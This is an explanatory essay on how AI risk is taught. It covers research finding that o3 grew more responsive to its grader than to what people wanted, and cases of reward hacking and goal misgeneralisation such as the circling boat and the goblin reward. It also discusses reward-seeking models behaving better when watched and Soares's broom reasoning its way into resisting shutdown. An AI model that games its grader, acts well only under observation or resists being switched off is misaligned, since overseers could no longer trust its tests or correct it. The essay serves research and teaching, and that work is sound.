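These experiments give good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, at the expense of what people want. They don't show how common this is, because o3's results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If another model showed no gap, they couldn't easily tell whether the model didn't seek reward or the documents had failed.

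The categories are still changing too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have defined "reward-seeker" too carelessly, and that several similar motives are at least as plausible but carry different risks. A newcomer who learns to recognise reward-seeking has learned a useful category, but specialists may soon redraw it.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning. People can check this forecast on each new model, provided the method keeps working. The researchers worry that it may stop working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had planted its beliefs.

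An argument for catastrophe also has to show that the system would keep such a motive once it is much more capable, that the motive would lead it to seek power, and that people would fail to notice or stop it. Researchers can test weaker versions of each step in existing systems. They can't observe how a system that doesn't exist yet would act when it could win, so people have to argue from existing systems, often by analogy.

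### Analogies as explanation and as evidence

Critics of AI risk analogies usually accept that an analogy can explain an idea, but they object that listeners, and sometimes speakers, mistake the explanation for evidence. Suppose someone compares AI to a chimpanzee that is charming when young and tears off its owner's face when grown. This shows how a creature can be friendly now and dangerous later. But the speaker could have picked a golden retriever, which is friendly all its life. Without a reason to think AI is more like the chimpanzee, the comparison shows only which outcome the speaker had in mind.

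A second complaint is that an analogy suggests more than the speaker intends. Someone who hears that AI is like an alien species may also picture a mind with no human ideas in it, although today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. These critics would accept the narrower claim that one aspect of AI is like one aspect of something else.

Some critics raise a different objection to the paperclip maximizer. They think the example conveys its scenario very well but find the scenario unlikely, because an intelligent system in an uncertain world has good reason not to commit entirely to one goal. Defenders answer that an AI system could pursue many goals cautiously without caring about people. They argue that its caution would protect its own plans, and that people might still interfere with those plans.

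Others defend the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. They think it shares the important features of the classic argument about AI, where a powerful system carries out an instruction its maker can't take back. If that argument now looks dated, they say, that isn't a flaw in the story. This is a fair defence of the story as an explanation, because its parts match those of the argument, but it doesn't help to show that the argument is true.

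Critics who prefer to extrapolate from present systems also reason from a known case to an unknown one when they say that future AI will be helpful because today's chatbots are. Chatbots are a much better source than the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", since future systems may be developed from them, but the critics still need to show that whatever makes chatbots helpful will last.

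Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly through parables, but then offer several analogies of their own. They also have a stake in the debate, since their company, Mechanize, does work that critics say will destroy the world. That is a reason to examine their comparisons as closely as anyone else's. The table lists what each side would have to show before an analogy could count as evidence.

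| Analogy | Conclusion | What its users would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution selected people for having offspring, but they came to want other things, such as ice cream | Training won't give AI the aims its makers want | Training leaves a system's aims as open as evolution left ours |
| People who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest will condemn it too | AI will care about what its makers train it to care about | AI acquires values as people do, without being born human |
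| Young dragons may obey, but grown ones will roast their masters | Safety methods that work on weak AI will fail on strong AI | Greater ability removes whatever made the methods work |
| Cars and planes became safer as engineers fixed one fault after another | AI will become safer in the same way | Faults will come to light while people can still fix them |

The first two comparisons address the same question. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can act only on genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They conclude that upbringing is the closer match and that "you do get what you train for". This difference does weaken the comparison with evolution. But o3's developers also adjusted the network directly, and later versions still moved towards the grader and away from what the documents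 said people wanted.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that we should expect a model trained on a grader's scores to pay attention to the grader. That would save the claim that training predicts behaviour, but the claim would no longer be reassuring, because developers can't train directly on what they intend, only on what a grader can score. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, but one model's attention to its grader is far from enough evidence for that.

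The dragons and the cars raise the question of whether people will get more than one chance to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every safety method has to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle stage, during which they expect people to find and fix problems. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

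The middle stage would help only if the problems showed up during it. A car with bad brakes doesn't brake better when an inspector is watching, but a reward-seeking model may behave better when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. A good result on a safety test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues would have to show that testers can detect this change in behaviour to use the car analogy as evidence, while Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that testers can't detect it to rule the analogy out. Højmark and colleagues did detect it, at least in o3.

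New findings are evidence for one side only if the two sides expected different results. Suppose a reader thinks the pessimists and the optimists are equally likely to be right. If the pessimists had given reward-seeking an 80 percent chance of growing during training and the optimists 20 percent, the o3 result would raise the reader's confidence in the pessimists from 50 to 80 percent. If both had said 80 percent, it would stay at 50. Barnett and colleagues already count reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating, among the most plausible risks from AI, so the real case may be closer to the one where both sides said 80 percent. The finding is still important for anyone who builds or tests AI, even if it doesn't help the reader choose between the two sides.

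## What the findings predict for newcomers to AI risk

Newcomers to AI risk are more likely to hear first about a boat that goes round in circles, or a machine that turns the world into paperclips, than about an experiment on o3. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, considers it almost obligatory to open a talk on the subject with the boat. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching exercise, gives students the same boat with discussion questions. The experiments on sorting, reminding and solved examples suggest what newcomers will take from such cases and what they will miss.

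### The stock cases

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

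In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, the coin game that Højmark and colleagues cite, without making this mistake in the score. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

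The agent still often picked up the coin, because coins can lie in its path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was looking for coins.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice is much older. In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, an apprentice orders a broom to fetch water for a bath, then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves keep fetching. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells the Disney version in his talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In his retelling, Mickey Mouse writes a program that gives the broom a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Goethe's apprentice gives a reasonable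 order that he can't stop, but Mickey has also left everything else he cares about out of the score.

Some newer cases involve language models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

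Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, deliberately created a problem like the coin's. They trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A, rewarding only correct answers, then tested them with the answers shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, hardly better than guessing. After training on shuffled answers, the same model got 67 percent right.

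The model with the biased training worked out the right number but chose the wrong option in about 29 percent of its answers. The habit also spread beyond mathematics. When given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, the model picked the harmful option in 84 percent of trials when it was option A, and never when it was option B.

### Settings and mechanisms

These cases differ in their setting and in what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways a system can end up with a goal its developers didn't intend. In *goal misspecification*, the developers give the system a poor substitute for what they want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training, which can happen even if every reward was correct. The table sorts the cases by setting and mechanism.

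| Setting | The stated objective was wrong | The objective was right, but the system learned another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Video game | The boat that circles for points | The agent that runs past the coin |
| Imagined machine | Mickey's broom; the paperclip maximizer as most people tell it | The paperclip maximizer as Yudkowsky meant it |
| Language model | The goblins | The model that always chooses A |

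Cases in the same row look alike, but the kind of repair a case needs depends on its column. A reward for finishing the race might have fixed the boat's behaviour, but the coin agent already had the right reward and needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

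Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. The reward for goblins applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet goblins also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. The bad reward explains how the habit started, but its spread looks more like the model learning the wrong general lesson. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's answers as training material, which probably reinforced the habit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that bad rewards and wrong general lessons can operate at once, and according to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, they can be hard to tell apart.

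Researchers also have to infer what a system has learned. The coin agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which. They found that the part of the program that chose the moves had learned a different goal from the part that estimated how well the game was going. It is therefore a simplification to say that "the agent" wanted to go right.

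The right-hand column also has less support from systems in everyday use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that misgeneralised goals were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. Mishra and colleagues have since shown that language models can acquire such a goal, but they deliberately built the flaw into the training, and some larger models kept solving the problems.

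### Two stories about paperclips

The paperclip maximizer appears in both columns because people tell it in two ways. Bostrom mentions paperclips twice. At first he only wants to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives, so he imagines one with a "completely arbitrary" goal and doesn't explain where it came from. Later he attributes the goal to a mistake by the programmers and warns that we should be careful what we wish for. Many readers have concluded that someone told the machine to make paperclips.

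According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on an internet forum about AI and reasoning, Yudkowsky instead meant that people give the AI some other goal, but it ends up with one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The goal might be to make molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. The dates don't show which version is the true one, since both men were writing about paperclips in 2003.

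Like Chi and colleagues' two rope problems, the paperclip stories look the same because they have the same machine and the same ending. They differ only in how the machine got its goal. The definition in *Paperclip maximizer* doesn't help a reader choose between them, because it covers only the agent's behavior. The agent always takes the action it expects to lead to more paperclips.

The difference matters for preventing the disaster, because the programmers should have asked more carefully if they asked for the wrong thing, but more careful wording might not have helped if the machine learned something other than what they asked for. In *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a forum reader who had learned the story as one about a badly chosen goal was baffled that Yudkowsky called that lesson "false and not valuable". Others explained that Yudkowsky had a different mechanism in mind.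 One of them also defended a version of the familiar story, in which a system that does exactly what people say needs extremely precise instructions.

### Are these worked examples?

A worked example in algebra includes every step from the problem to the answer, but most stock cases include only the beginning and the end. Bostrom, for example, goes from a mistake in a goal system to factories in space in one sentence.

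The blog post *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) collects five such stories, none of which made the post's writer think "yes, I see how that could happen". More detail doesn't necessarily make a story more convincing. The longest of the five, by Tim Urban, is about Turry, a program that practises writing marketing notes by hand. Its engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on earth is dead, and Turry starts covering the planet with notes. Urban describes the company, the handwriting samples and the engineers' debate about the internet, but skips the month in which Turry works out how to kill everyone.

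Soares's broom is closer to a worked example. Suppose the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, so another pail of water could make the broom 99.95 percent sure, which would raise its expected score by 0.0005. A flooded workshop would lower Mickey's score by 10 points on the scale Soares invents for him, but it wouldn't change the broom's score, so the broom fetches the pail.

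The same reasoning explains why the broom might resist Mickey's attempts to stop it. If it can predict that it won't fill the cauldron if someone switches it off, plans that keep it switched on will score higher. A beginner can follow each of these steps and argue with them. But Soares assumes that the broom can predict the results of its actions and search for good ones, which he says is "basically the whole problem of AI".

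### The boat, step by step

Soares's broom is imaginary, but OpenAI's boat really did go round in circles. OpenAI reports the 20 percent advantage without the points behind it, so the numbers here are invented to match. Suppose a boat needs 100 seconds to finish the race and collects 1,000 points on the way. In the lagoon, it knocks over three targets worth 20 points each every five seconds. In 100 seconds it goes round 20 times:

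20 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 points

Circling earns 1,200 points, 20 percent more than the 1,000 from racing. A 300-point bonus for finishing would make racing worth more, at 1,300, unless the game lets the boat circle for longer. In 200 seconds of circling, the boat earns 2,400. Whoever sets the bonus therefore has to know how long the boat can keep circling.

Getting from here to a catastrophe takes several more steps. The table lists each step, the assumption behind it, and a reason to doubt that assumption.

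| Step | What it assumes | Point of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers want the boat to finish, but reward points | They think points go with finishing | They could easily have rewarded finishing as well |
| 2. Circling earns more than racing | Targets reappear and the game continues | Another course might have no such lagoon |
| 3. The agent learns to circle | It comes across the lagoon during training | Another training run might miss it |
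| 4. Developers of far more capable AI also reward a poor substitute for what they want | Nobody can score exactly what people want | Human feedback may make the substitute good enough |
| 5. The AI finds a harmful way to score well | Some high-scoring actions do great harm, and it can carry them out | The boat's tricks were harmless |
| 6. Nobody stops it in time | The harm is hidden or sudden, or the AI resists | Anyone watching could see that the boat was on fire |

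OpenAI observed steps 1 to 3. Steps 4 to 6 are an argument about systems that don't exist yet, and the boat example supports them only by showing that a mistake of this kind is possible. There is other evidence on step 4. OpenAI's suggestions for avoiding such mistakes included learning from human demonstrations and feedback, but nearly ten years later, o3 was still becoming more responsive to its grader and less responsive to what people wanted. The boat example offers almost no support for step 6, though Soares's broom example does include an argument for it.

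Retellings can also change the steps they keep. DeepMind (2020) presents the points for hitting targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for progress towards a goal. In that version, the designers chose a bad way to guide the boat to the finish. In OpenAI's original, the points were the game's own score, and the mistake was an assumption about what they measured.

### Six predictions

The percentages in the next table are rough judgments of how likely each prediction is to hold up in a well-run experiment. "Newcomers" are adults who have read little or nothing about AI risk.

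| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers group cases by setting | 70% | When setting and mechanism conflict, they group at least as much by mechanism |
| Newcomers who know a case miss the same mechanism in an unfamiliar system | 85% | A week later, most of them name it without a hint |
| One vivid case reduces the number of other failures people think of | 50% | They list at least as many other failures as people who read no case |
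| Comparing two cases from different settings works better than studying one | 75% | Those who compared two are no more likely to name the mechanism in a new system |
| Spelled-out steps help beginners more than experienced engineers | 65% | Engineers benefit just as much |
| People carry over features peculiar to the case | 65% | They bring up these features no more often than people who read no case |

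Beginners in Chi and colleagues' study grouped spring problems together, so newcomers will probably group the boat with the coin agent, because both come from video games. This prediction is uncertain mainly because results like these depend so much on the choice of cards. Newcomers also already have a category for one of the two mechanisms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by MIRI, compares a badly specified objective to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for. Raynal and colleagues found that a familiar pattern can bring distant cases to mind, so some people may group the boat with the broom without help.

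The same category could lead people to mistake the second mechanism for the first. *1hr talk intro to AGI safety* recommends the Sorcerer's Apprentice because machines "do the exact thing that we tell them to do". This is true of the boat, but the coin agent was rewarded for getting the coin and learned to do something else. A newcomer who knows only the idea of a careless wish will look for the mistake in the coin agent's reward, where there isn't one.

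The prediction with the strongest support is that newcomers will miss a familiar mechanism in a new system. Few of Gick and Holyoak's participants used the fortress story without a hint, even minutes after memorising it. It is harder to recall the boat example from a lecture last year when judging a program that allocates hospital beds. The task would be easier for someone who already knew of hospitals that manipulate their waiting-time figures.

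It is much less certain that one vivid case crowds out other ideas. In Gick and Holyoak's research, students who read the fortress story had nearly as many ideas in total as those who didn't. Newcomers to AI risk may start with few ideas beyond killer robots, in which case the boat example could prompt them to think of more.

Two cases should work better than one if people compare them. Catrambone and Holyoak's students gained little from reading a second story without comparing it to the first. The choice of pair also determines what people learn. The boat and the goblins share a bad reward but have different settings, so comparing them should bring out that mechanism. The boat and the coin agent are both from games but went wrong in different ways, so comparing them should help people tell the mechanisms apart.

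Introductions to AI risk don't always include both kinds of pair. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) gives three examples: a simulated robot that grows tall and falls over instead of running, a game-playing agent that exploits a bug for infinite points, and a recommendation program that promotes outrage because it gets clicks. The settings differ, but in all three the designers measured the wrong thing. Readers who compare them could learn to recognise a bad measure without learning that a system can also go wrong with a good one.

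Spelled-out steps should help beginners most, given the well-established expertise reversal effect. But someone can be an expert on some steps and a beginner on others. An engineer who trains models already knows why the boat circles and may find steps 1 to 3 tedious. They may never have thought about step 6, though, and could need as much help with it as anyone else. The prediction is therefore safest for the technical steps.

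Newcomers will probably carry over features that don't matter, as the medical students did when they learned about muscles from a rowing crew. Someone who knows only the paperclip story may think that the danger requires a foolish request, a single obsessive goal, or a factory. The boat example could mislead people in a more worrying way. Because the boat is on fire and going backwards, they may expect an AI with the wrong goal to look broken, even though the coin agent played perfectly until someone moved the coin.

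### An experiment that could test them

One randomised experiment could test all six predictions. The researchers would recruit two groups who don't know the stock cases, beginners and engineers with a few years' experience of training AI models. They would then randomly assign the members of each group to the conditions in this table.

| Participants | What they study |
|---|---|
| Beginners | A text about AI that describes no failure |
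| Beginners | One case, outcome only |
| Beginners | One case, with its steps |
| Beginners | Two cases with the same mechanism, outcomes only, with specific questions comparing them |
| Engineers | One case, outcome only |
| Engineers | One case, with its steps |

Everyone should spend the same time reading, so the groups with one short case would also get an unrelated text. In each group that studies a case, half would read about a bad reward and the other half about a misgeneralised goal. The researchers could pair the boat with the goblins, and the coin agent with the model that always chooses A. If people were better at spotting bad rewards than misgeneralised goals, that would support the idea that they already have a category for careless wishes.

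A week later, a different experimenter would invite the participants to what looks like a separate study. They would read about two AI systems in unfamiliar settings and list everything that could go wrong with each. One would be a program that a council rewards for reducing the number of open pothole complaints. It could close complaints without repairing anything. The other would be a warehouse robot trained to fetch damaged boxes, all of which happened to have red tape on them during training. In a new warehouse, it might fetch anything with red tape.

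People who haven't seen the cases must find these problems hard, or there will be no room for improvement. The researchers should try out several systems beforehand and keep those where few people name the mechanism unaided. Raters who don't know what each participant studied would then score the lists for:

- whether the participant names the mechanism from the earlier case
- how many other distinct failures the participant lists
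- whether features peculiar to the case appear, such as a single obsessive goal or a system that visibly malfunctions

Participants would next get a hint that last week's reading might help, then explain step by step how one of the failures could happen. To compare beginners with engineers, raters would score these explanations from 0 to 10. Some questions could come from the survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), which was checked with eight experts. None of this would show whether anyone's estimate of the risk is correct.

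Participants would sort cards last, because the cards could reveal the mechanisms. The researchers would write 12 new cases, two for each combination of setting and mechanism, so 12 pairs of cards would share only a setting and 24 would share only a mechanism. Someone who sorts purely by setting would group together all 12 of the same-setting pairs and none of the 24 same-mechanism pairs. For each participant, the researchers would compare the percentage of each kind of pair grouped together.

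### How many people it would take

For the comparison between one case and two, suppose that 15 percent of people name the mechanism after studying one case and 30 percent after comparing two. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With success rates of 0.15 and 0.30, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3375 ÷ 0.0225, or 118 people in each group.

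Testing whether steps help beginners more than engineers takes more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Suppose the steps raise beginners' explanation scores by half a standard deviation and don't change engineers' scores at all. The number in each of the four groups is then:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² = 126

Six groups of 126 make 756 people. If a fifth of them don't return after a week, the researchers must start with 158 in each group, or 948 in all. That sample would also give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations in the number of other failures people list. They could easily miss a smaller narrowing effect.

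A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't by itself refute a prediction. With 126 people in each group and success rates like those above, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 10 percentage points on either side of the measured difference. If people who compared two cases did no better than those given only one, the researchers could rule out an advantage of 15 points, but not one of 5.

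The engineers would be the hardest to recruit. If the steps help beginners only 0.3 standard deviations more than they help engineers, each of those four groups needs 349 people, so the study would need nearly 700 engineers even if everyone returns. A team that can't recruit that many could leave the engineers out and still test the other five predictions.

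## What is known about how people learn AI risk

Researchers don't seem to have tested any of the six predictions directly. A few surveys and one small experiment bear on two of them, that newcomers group cases by setting and that one vivid case crowds out other ideas. There is even less evidence on the other four, which concern recognising a mechanism in a new system, comparing two cases, spelling out the steps, and carrying over features peculiar to a case. Most studies in this area measure how worried or persuaded people are rather than what they understand, which is harder to measure.

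### What people think could go wrong

The survey by Li and colleagues comes closest to a test. In August 2025 they recruited 960 Americans online and gave each one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Many of the scenarios came from reported incidents. In one, someone preparing a trivia night asks which African countries start with K, and Waso answers that there are none, overlooking Kenya. In another, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a nut-free recipe, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts.

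The researchers wrote two scenarios for each of 12 *failure modes*, recurring ways that AI systems, or the people who make and use them, cause harm. They classed both the trivia and recipe scenarios as failures of common sense. About half the participants read only what the person wanted from Waso and said what could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

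In a different task, eight specialists in responsible AI each read 12 complete scenarios and used a list of defined failure modes to pick the ones that best explained each outcome. They then said whether they agreed with the researchers' explanation. Four specialists read each scenario, and for 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of them agreed.

Ordinary participants never saw the list, so nobody can score their answers against the experts', but the answers still show which failures participants thought of unaided. Of those who were asked what could go wrong, 27 percent described the chatbot making something up, and 28 percent described an answer that was poor in some other way. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the misuse of people's data, although the experts agreed that several of the scenarios illustrated these risks.

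People seem to think of failures they can see on the screen and to overlook those that begin earlier, when a company collects data or designs a product. This fits their experience, since 93 percent of the participants used such tools. The scenarios may have exaggerated the pattern, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine being the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm on purpose. The boat's score and the coin agent's training also went wrong long before anyone saw the result, so newcomers may find such failures hard to think of too, although none of the 12 failure modes is a system that pursues the wrong goal.

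Li and colleagues also found that the harms people named depended on the setting. Participants mentioned false beliefs, wasted time and loss of trust for the trivia night, and bodily injury for the recipe. They named much the same harms whether or not they had read what went wrong.

This is weak support for the prediction that newcomers group cases by setting. A wrong quiz answer doesn't endanger anyone's health, so even an expert who saw the same mechanism in both scenarios would name different harms. Each participant also saw only one of the two scenarios, so the study can't show whether people think they belong together. The trivia scenario is also a doubtful example, because it is one of the three on which at least two of the four experts rejected the researchers' explanation.

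### How voters and AI experts group large risks

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 400 registered US voters with about 120 AI experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, such as financial meltdown, terrorist attacks with AI weapons, and the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact.

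The researchers then looked for groups of risks whose ratings rose and fell together, with a correlation above 0.5. Four groups appeared in both voters' and experts' ratings of impact: misuse, catastrophes, damage to public information, and threats to world politics. Only the experts' ratings linked great-power war and authoritarian rule to catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation, while cyberattacks and the collapse of reliable information were linked to economic harm only in the voters' ratings.

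Voters and experts differed more in their likelihood ratings. Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to expect political conflict, and those who expected political conflict tended to expect catastrophe. The experts' ratings had few such links. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts treat these risks as more independent than voters do.

That could be the difference between beginners and experts that the card-sorting studies predict, but ratings can correlate even when no one groups the risks. Suppose half the voters distrust technology and rate every risk 4, while the other half rate every risk 2. All the ratings would then correlate perfectly, even if no one had thought about how the risks were connected. Voters may have differed from one another more than experts did in how worried they were overall. Also, most of the 18 risks are outcomes, such as a war or a crash,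 which someone could group sensibly without knowing how an AI system could cause them.

### Whether a vivid case crowds out other ideas

One small experiment varied whether people read examples. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to fill in a form about the benefits and harms of a healthcare AI system. One group started immediately, and another first read short AI-written stories in which such systems help or harm someone. A third group read the stories and discussed them with simulated experts before filling in the form.

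Among those who read no stories, three kinds of harm made up 79 percent of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and loss of privacy. The other groups' answers were more varied. To measure variety, the researchers sorted the answers into 17 types and calculated the *entropy*:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers that belong to one type. If the answers were spread evenly over eight types, H would be 3, because 2³ = 8. In general, 2 to the power H is the number of equally common types that would give the same H.

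| Before filling in the form | Entropy of harms | Equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

These results count only slightly against the prediction that a vivid case narrows people's thinking. The entropy describes a whole group's answers, while the prediction is about individuals. If 15 people each think of a different harm, the group's answers are very varied even though each person had only one idea. Participants may also have repeated harms they had just read about or heard from the simulated experts. They read about both benefits and harms, which is different from hearing about one memorable disaster. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

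The survey about Waso has the same limitation. When asked about AI's impact in general, participants who saw any downside mostly mentioned job losses, environmental damage, and the loss of creativity or critical thinking. When given a scenario, they named a wider range of harms, including financial loss and injury. But the survey used 24 scenarios, which could account for much of the variety.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who encountered stories of AI causing extinction became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms that AI already causes. The overview treats this as evidence against the worry that such stories simply distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they distract funders and regulators. The study doesn't settle the prediction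 about newcomers, since someone can remain concerned about biased software and still not think of bias when looking over a new system.

### Knowing the terms and being worried

Soares's broom has a reason to resist being switched off, and it would have one with almost any other goal too. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that the same means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, are useful for many different goals. It is central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous even if nobody gives it a harmful goal.

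Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew several terms, including instrumental convergence. Two-thirds were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Only 2 percent were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

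This finding supports one assumption behind the prediction about engineers, which is that a person can be an expert on how AI systems learn and a beginner on why they might be dangerous. It doesn't show whether spelled-out steps would help engineers. It may also exaggerate how little the respondents knew. About 41 percent were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised machine learning tool, so the gaps in their vocabulary weren't limited to safety. And 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence implies, so some of them evidently knew the idea but not the term.

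People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about AI risk makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. They may also choose to work on it. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.3 for academics.

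A rough calculation shows how much this small group could matter. Suppose that familiarity and concern had no connection at all among the safety researchers, or among everyone else. Suppose also that safety researchers scored two points higher on familiarity, and that the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3. Field reports a standard deviation of about 1.2 for agreement. The difference between the two groups would then produce this correlation across the whole sample:

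0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) = −0.18

The first two numbers are the shares of safety researchers and of everyone else, and the next two are the gaps in familiarity and agreement. So people's choice of career could explain most of the −0.23, even if learning the term changed no one's mind. The sample could also be misleading in other ways, because only about a tenth of the people who received the survey answered it.

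The survey included an experiment on whether reading changes minds. Each participant received one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

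Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes' reading. It therefore rules out an effect that large, but not a modest one.

### Persuasion without a test of understanding

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions last. Of the about 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

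For the main question, people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The table shows how the change varied with what people said they already knew, leaving out one person who had never heard the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
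|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, but this gives little support to the prediction that explanations help beginners more than experts, because Kestin and Soares didn't ask anyone to explain the argument. People who know little about a subject tend to be moved more by any new argument, sound or not. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, but confidence is no guide to how well someone understands a subject.

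The design also leaves other explanations open. It had no comparison group, and people who have just heard an author argue for something may feel they ought to agree. Respondents reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, so those who felt they had learned a lot may have decided they had known little before.

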